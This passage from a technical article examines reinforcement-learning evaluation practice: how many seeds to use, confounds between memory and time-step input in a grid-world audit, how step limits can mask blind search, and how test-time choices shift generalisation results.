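The choice of levels can also decide whether a result counts as significant. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) compared two network designs on Heist, a Procgen game. Testing the same trained networks on three random draws of unseen levels gave p-values for the difference that ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. Procgen draws new levels for each evaluation unless the researcher fixes the seed, so repeating the test could have changed the conclusion.

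The main XLand-MiniGrid experiments tested on 4,096 random tasks, which keeps the standard error of a success rate from task sampling below 1 point. More tasks would add little precision, but the experiments used only three to five training seeds.

### Size, memory or the time step

The 25-point gap is real, but the two agents differ in more than memory. The recurrent agent has nearly four times as many parameters and can track how many steps have passed. Reveron-Fonseca therefore trained more agents, changing one of these things at a time. He trained them for longer, 300,000 steps, with 10 or 20 new seeds per agent. The final test used a sealed set of 64 layouts that no agent had trained or been tested on, and he settled on the main analysis before opening it.

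| Agent | Uses memory | Receives the time step | Success on the sealed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | yes | no | 95.0% |
| Recurrent, memory erased at every step | no | no | 67.0% |
| Recurrent, memory erased at every step | no | yes | 91.5% |
| Memory-free, same size as the recurrent agent | no | no | 65.1% |
| Memory-free, same size as the recurrent agent | no | yes | 91.7% |
| Memory-free, small | no | no | 61.9% |
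| Memory-free, small | no | yes | 90.7% |

Size made little difference. The larger memory-free network beat the small one by 3.2 points, with an interval that includes zero.

Erasing the recurrent agent's memory at every step lowered its score by 28 points, and the agent did worse on all 20 seeds. Erasing the memory also takes away the agent's ability to count, so the drop doesn't prove that the agent needs to remember what it has seen.

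The last control adds one number to the input, the current step divided by 32. This raised the score of the memory-free network of the same size from 65.1 to 91.7 per cent. The recurrent agent's lead was then 3.3 points, below the 15 points that Reveron-Fonseca had set before the experiment as the minimum to support the memory explanation. Removing the recurrent agent's memory had lowered its score by 28 points, and adding the time step restored 24 of them.

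The gap between the small memory-free agent and the recurrent agent on the sealed set was 34 points. Width accounts for 9 per cent of the gap, the time step for 78 per cent and everything else about the recurrent agent for 13 per cent. The shares for width and the time step depend on which is added first. If the small network is given the time step before it is widened, the time step accounts for about 84 per cent and width for about 3 per cent. It is unknown whether the remaining 13 per cent comes from remembering the scene or from keeping better time.

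One control, an agent that received its last four views as well as the time step, succeeded in a surprisingly low 74.2 per cent of trials, 17.5 points below the agent without the extra views. It could in principle have ignored those views, so the low score must have something to do with training. If this had been the only control, the recurrent agent would have led by about 22 points, and the lead would still have seemed to be due to memory.

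### Why knowing the time helps

Suppose the agent, standing in front of the red ball, earns a reward of 0.86 for picking it up at step 5 but only 0.16 at step 30. The view is the same in both cases, so a network without memory has to predict the same reward for both, perhaps 0.5. Training strengthens actions that turn out better than predicted and weakens those that turn out worse. It therefore discourages picking up the ball at step 30, even though nothing better was possible.

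The way the audit's training algorithm handles the time limit may make this worse. When time runs out, the algorithm uses the network's prediction of future reward in place of the rewards that would have followed. It may then credit an agent that fails to pick up the ball with more reward than one that picks it up late.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues had already described the general problem in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In one example, an agent has three steps on a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points, and each move loses 1 point. An agent that receives the remaining time as input stays where it is when both goals are out of reach, while an agent without that input heads for the nearer goal and loses points without reaching it.

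The recurrent agent in the audit had learned to track the current step. A linear formula could estimate the step from the agent's hidden state, explaining 84 per cent of the variation in step number. The same method explained 52 per cent for an untrained network, because a hidden state drifts as inputs accumulate. The current view alone contained no usable information about the step.

The audit covers one task, one training algorithm and very small networks. Reveron-Fonseca added three agents after seeing some of the results, and all three used only ten seeds. They were a memory-free network of matched size without the time step, and versions of the small and memory-erased agents with the time step added. He also did not try a reward that stays the same over time, which would test the explanation more directly.

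The same problem could affect other grid worlds. Farama's *Four Rooms* page gives the same reward formula for MiniGrid, and the maze in JaxUED, a library for curriculum research, uses it by default, though researchers can switch it off.

The audit's implications for meta-reinforcement learning are less clear, because the audit didn't cover it. Knowing the time doesn't tell an agent which object is correct in a new task, so an agent's ability to track time can't easily explain why AdA solves more tasks after several trials. Researchers could check this by wiping an agent's memory only between trials. The agent could still count steps within a trial, but would lose everything it had learned about the task in earlier trials.

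### Step limits and blind search

A time limit can also hide an agent's lack of memory. Suppose a trivial XLand-MiniGrid task has four objects, the agent has to hold one of them, and fetching an object takes 60 steps. One agent remembers the right object from earlier trials, while another forgets everything between trials and tries the objects in random order each time.

| Step limit | Forgetful agent: success | average reward | Agent that remembers: success | average reward |
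|---|---|---|---|---|
| 507 | 100% | 0.73 | 100% | 0.89 |
| 120 | 50% | 0.16 | 100% | 0.55 |

Blind search always works with the longer limit, so only the falling reward distinguishes the two agents. With the shorter limit, the forgetful agent has time to try only two objects and fails half of its trials.

A very short time limit would make the larger tasks impossible, because the agent needs time for up to 14 reactions. Nikulin and colleagues describe their default limit, three times the grid area, as a heuristic. Distractor rules also make blind search less likely to succeed, but the trivial benchmark has none, so a fairly high score there is weak evidence that an agent remembers anything from one trial to the next.

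The maze in InstaDeep's Jumanji library allows twice as many steps as there are cells and gives a reward of 1 however late within that limit the agent succeeds. The audit's limit of 32 steps is much stricter than XLand-MiniGrid's default, which would be 147 on a 7 by 7 grid.

### Shortcuts in other memory tests

Random variation in the tasks can also hide a lack of memory. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) examines a MiniGrid task in which the agent sees a cue, walks down a corridor and has to use the cue at the end. One agent that could look back only 14 steps had a high success rate when corridor lengths varied so that it needed the cue after 7 to 22 steps, but it failed when every corridor required it to look back 22 steps. The shorter corridors had raised its average in the varied test.

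Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, propose first checking whether missing information limits agents' performance. The check compares otherwise similar agents trained with more and with less information about the state. If the extra information doesn't help, a memory that recovers it is unlikely to help either. In several simulated robot tasks, recurrent agents with partial information beat memory-free agents that received the full state, so something other than recovering the missing information must have contributed to their advantage. Reveron-Fonseca had planned a fully observable version of his task but did not run it.

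Tao and colleagues also found that wider networks and more parallel copies of the environment could change scores considerably, even when the total number of steps stayed the same. If two studies use different numbers of copies, that may explain part of the difference in their scores.

### Studies with one to five seeds

If other comparisons varied as much between seeds as the audit's did, with a standard deviation of 12 points, their 95 per cent intervals would look like this:

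| Paired seeds | Interval around the measured gap |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±30 points |
| 5 | ±15 points |
| 10 | ±9 points |
| 20 | ±6 points |

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in a benchmark of physics tasks. The intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and the team chose to use ten. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) recommends at least five runs on MiniHack as a compromise between reliability and the resources required.

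The figure of 12 points doesn't apply directly to other experiments, because the spread depends on the task and the method. In *PACE* (2026), agents trained with prioritised level replay solved a 16-room MiniGrid maze 54 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 39 points over ten seeds. Some runs must therefore have solved the maze almost every time and others hardly ever. Researchers would need about 240 seeds per method to detect a 10-point difference with this much spread. DeepMind's single-seed comparisons of AdA rely on a check in which the median score varied by only about 0.04.

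A few seeds can be enough to detect a large effect. For example, the RL² baseline's low scores on the hardest fifth of tasks are unlikely to be due to chance, even with only five training runs. Small differences between methods, or changes in their ranking, need much more evidence.

### Choices in the test itself

Having an agent always take its most probable action, instead of sampling one, is one way to remove evaluation noise, but it can greatly change how the agent behaves. Keshari tested the same networks both ways on unseen levels of the Procgen game Miner. They scored 5.93 with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action, while a policy that acted entirely at random scored 1.17. An agent that always takes its most probable action may get stuck repeating a move that makes no progress, though Keshari did not establish that this was the cause. In Fruitbot, another Procgen game, taking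 the most probable action did better than sampling.

He also measured the random policy's score on both training and test levels, and recommends reporting it alongside any generalisation gap. In Heist, longer training raised the agents' average score on training levels to 6.94, well above the random policy's 3.54. On test levels the agents scored 3.00 and the random policy 3.15. The gap grew only because the agents improved on the training levels, while on test levels they did no better than the random policy throughout.

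*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) builds several of these precautions into a test of unfamiliar rules. The world is a row of 32 black or white cells. At each step the agent flips one cell, and a hidden rule then updates every cell based on its own colour and its two neighbours' colours. The goal is to turn the whole row white. Every agent receives the time step, and each method has 20 training seeds. One of the best agents succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time with rules from training and 5.6 per cent with new ones, a drop of 2.6 percentage points with a narrow interval of 2.4 to 2.8.

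That narrow interval accounts for random variation between training runs but not for the choice of rules. Of the 30 rules that Pan held out, 22 produce chaotic patterns, and success varied considerably with the type of rule. Part of the drop may therefore have occurred because the held-out rules were harder, not because they were unfamiliar, and more training seeds could not separate the two effects.
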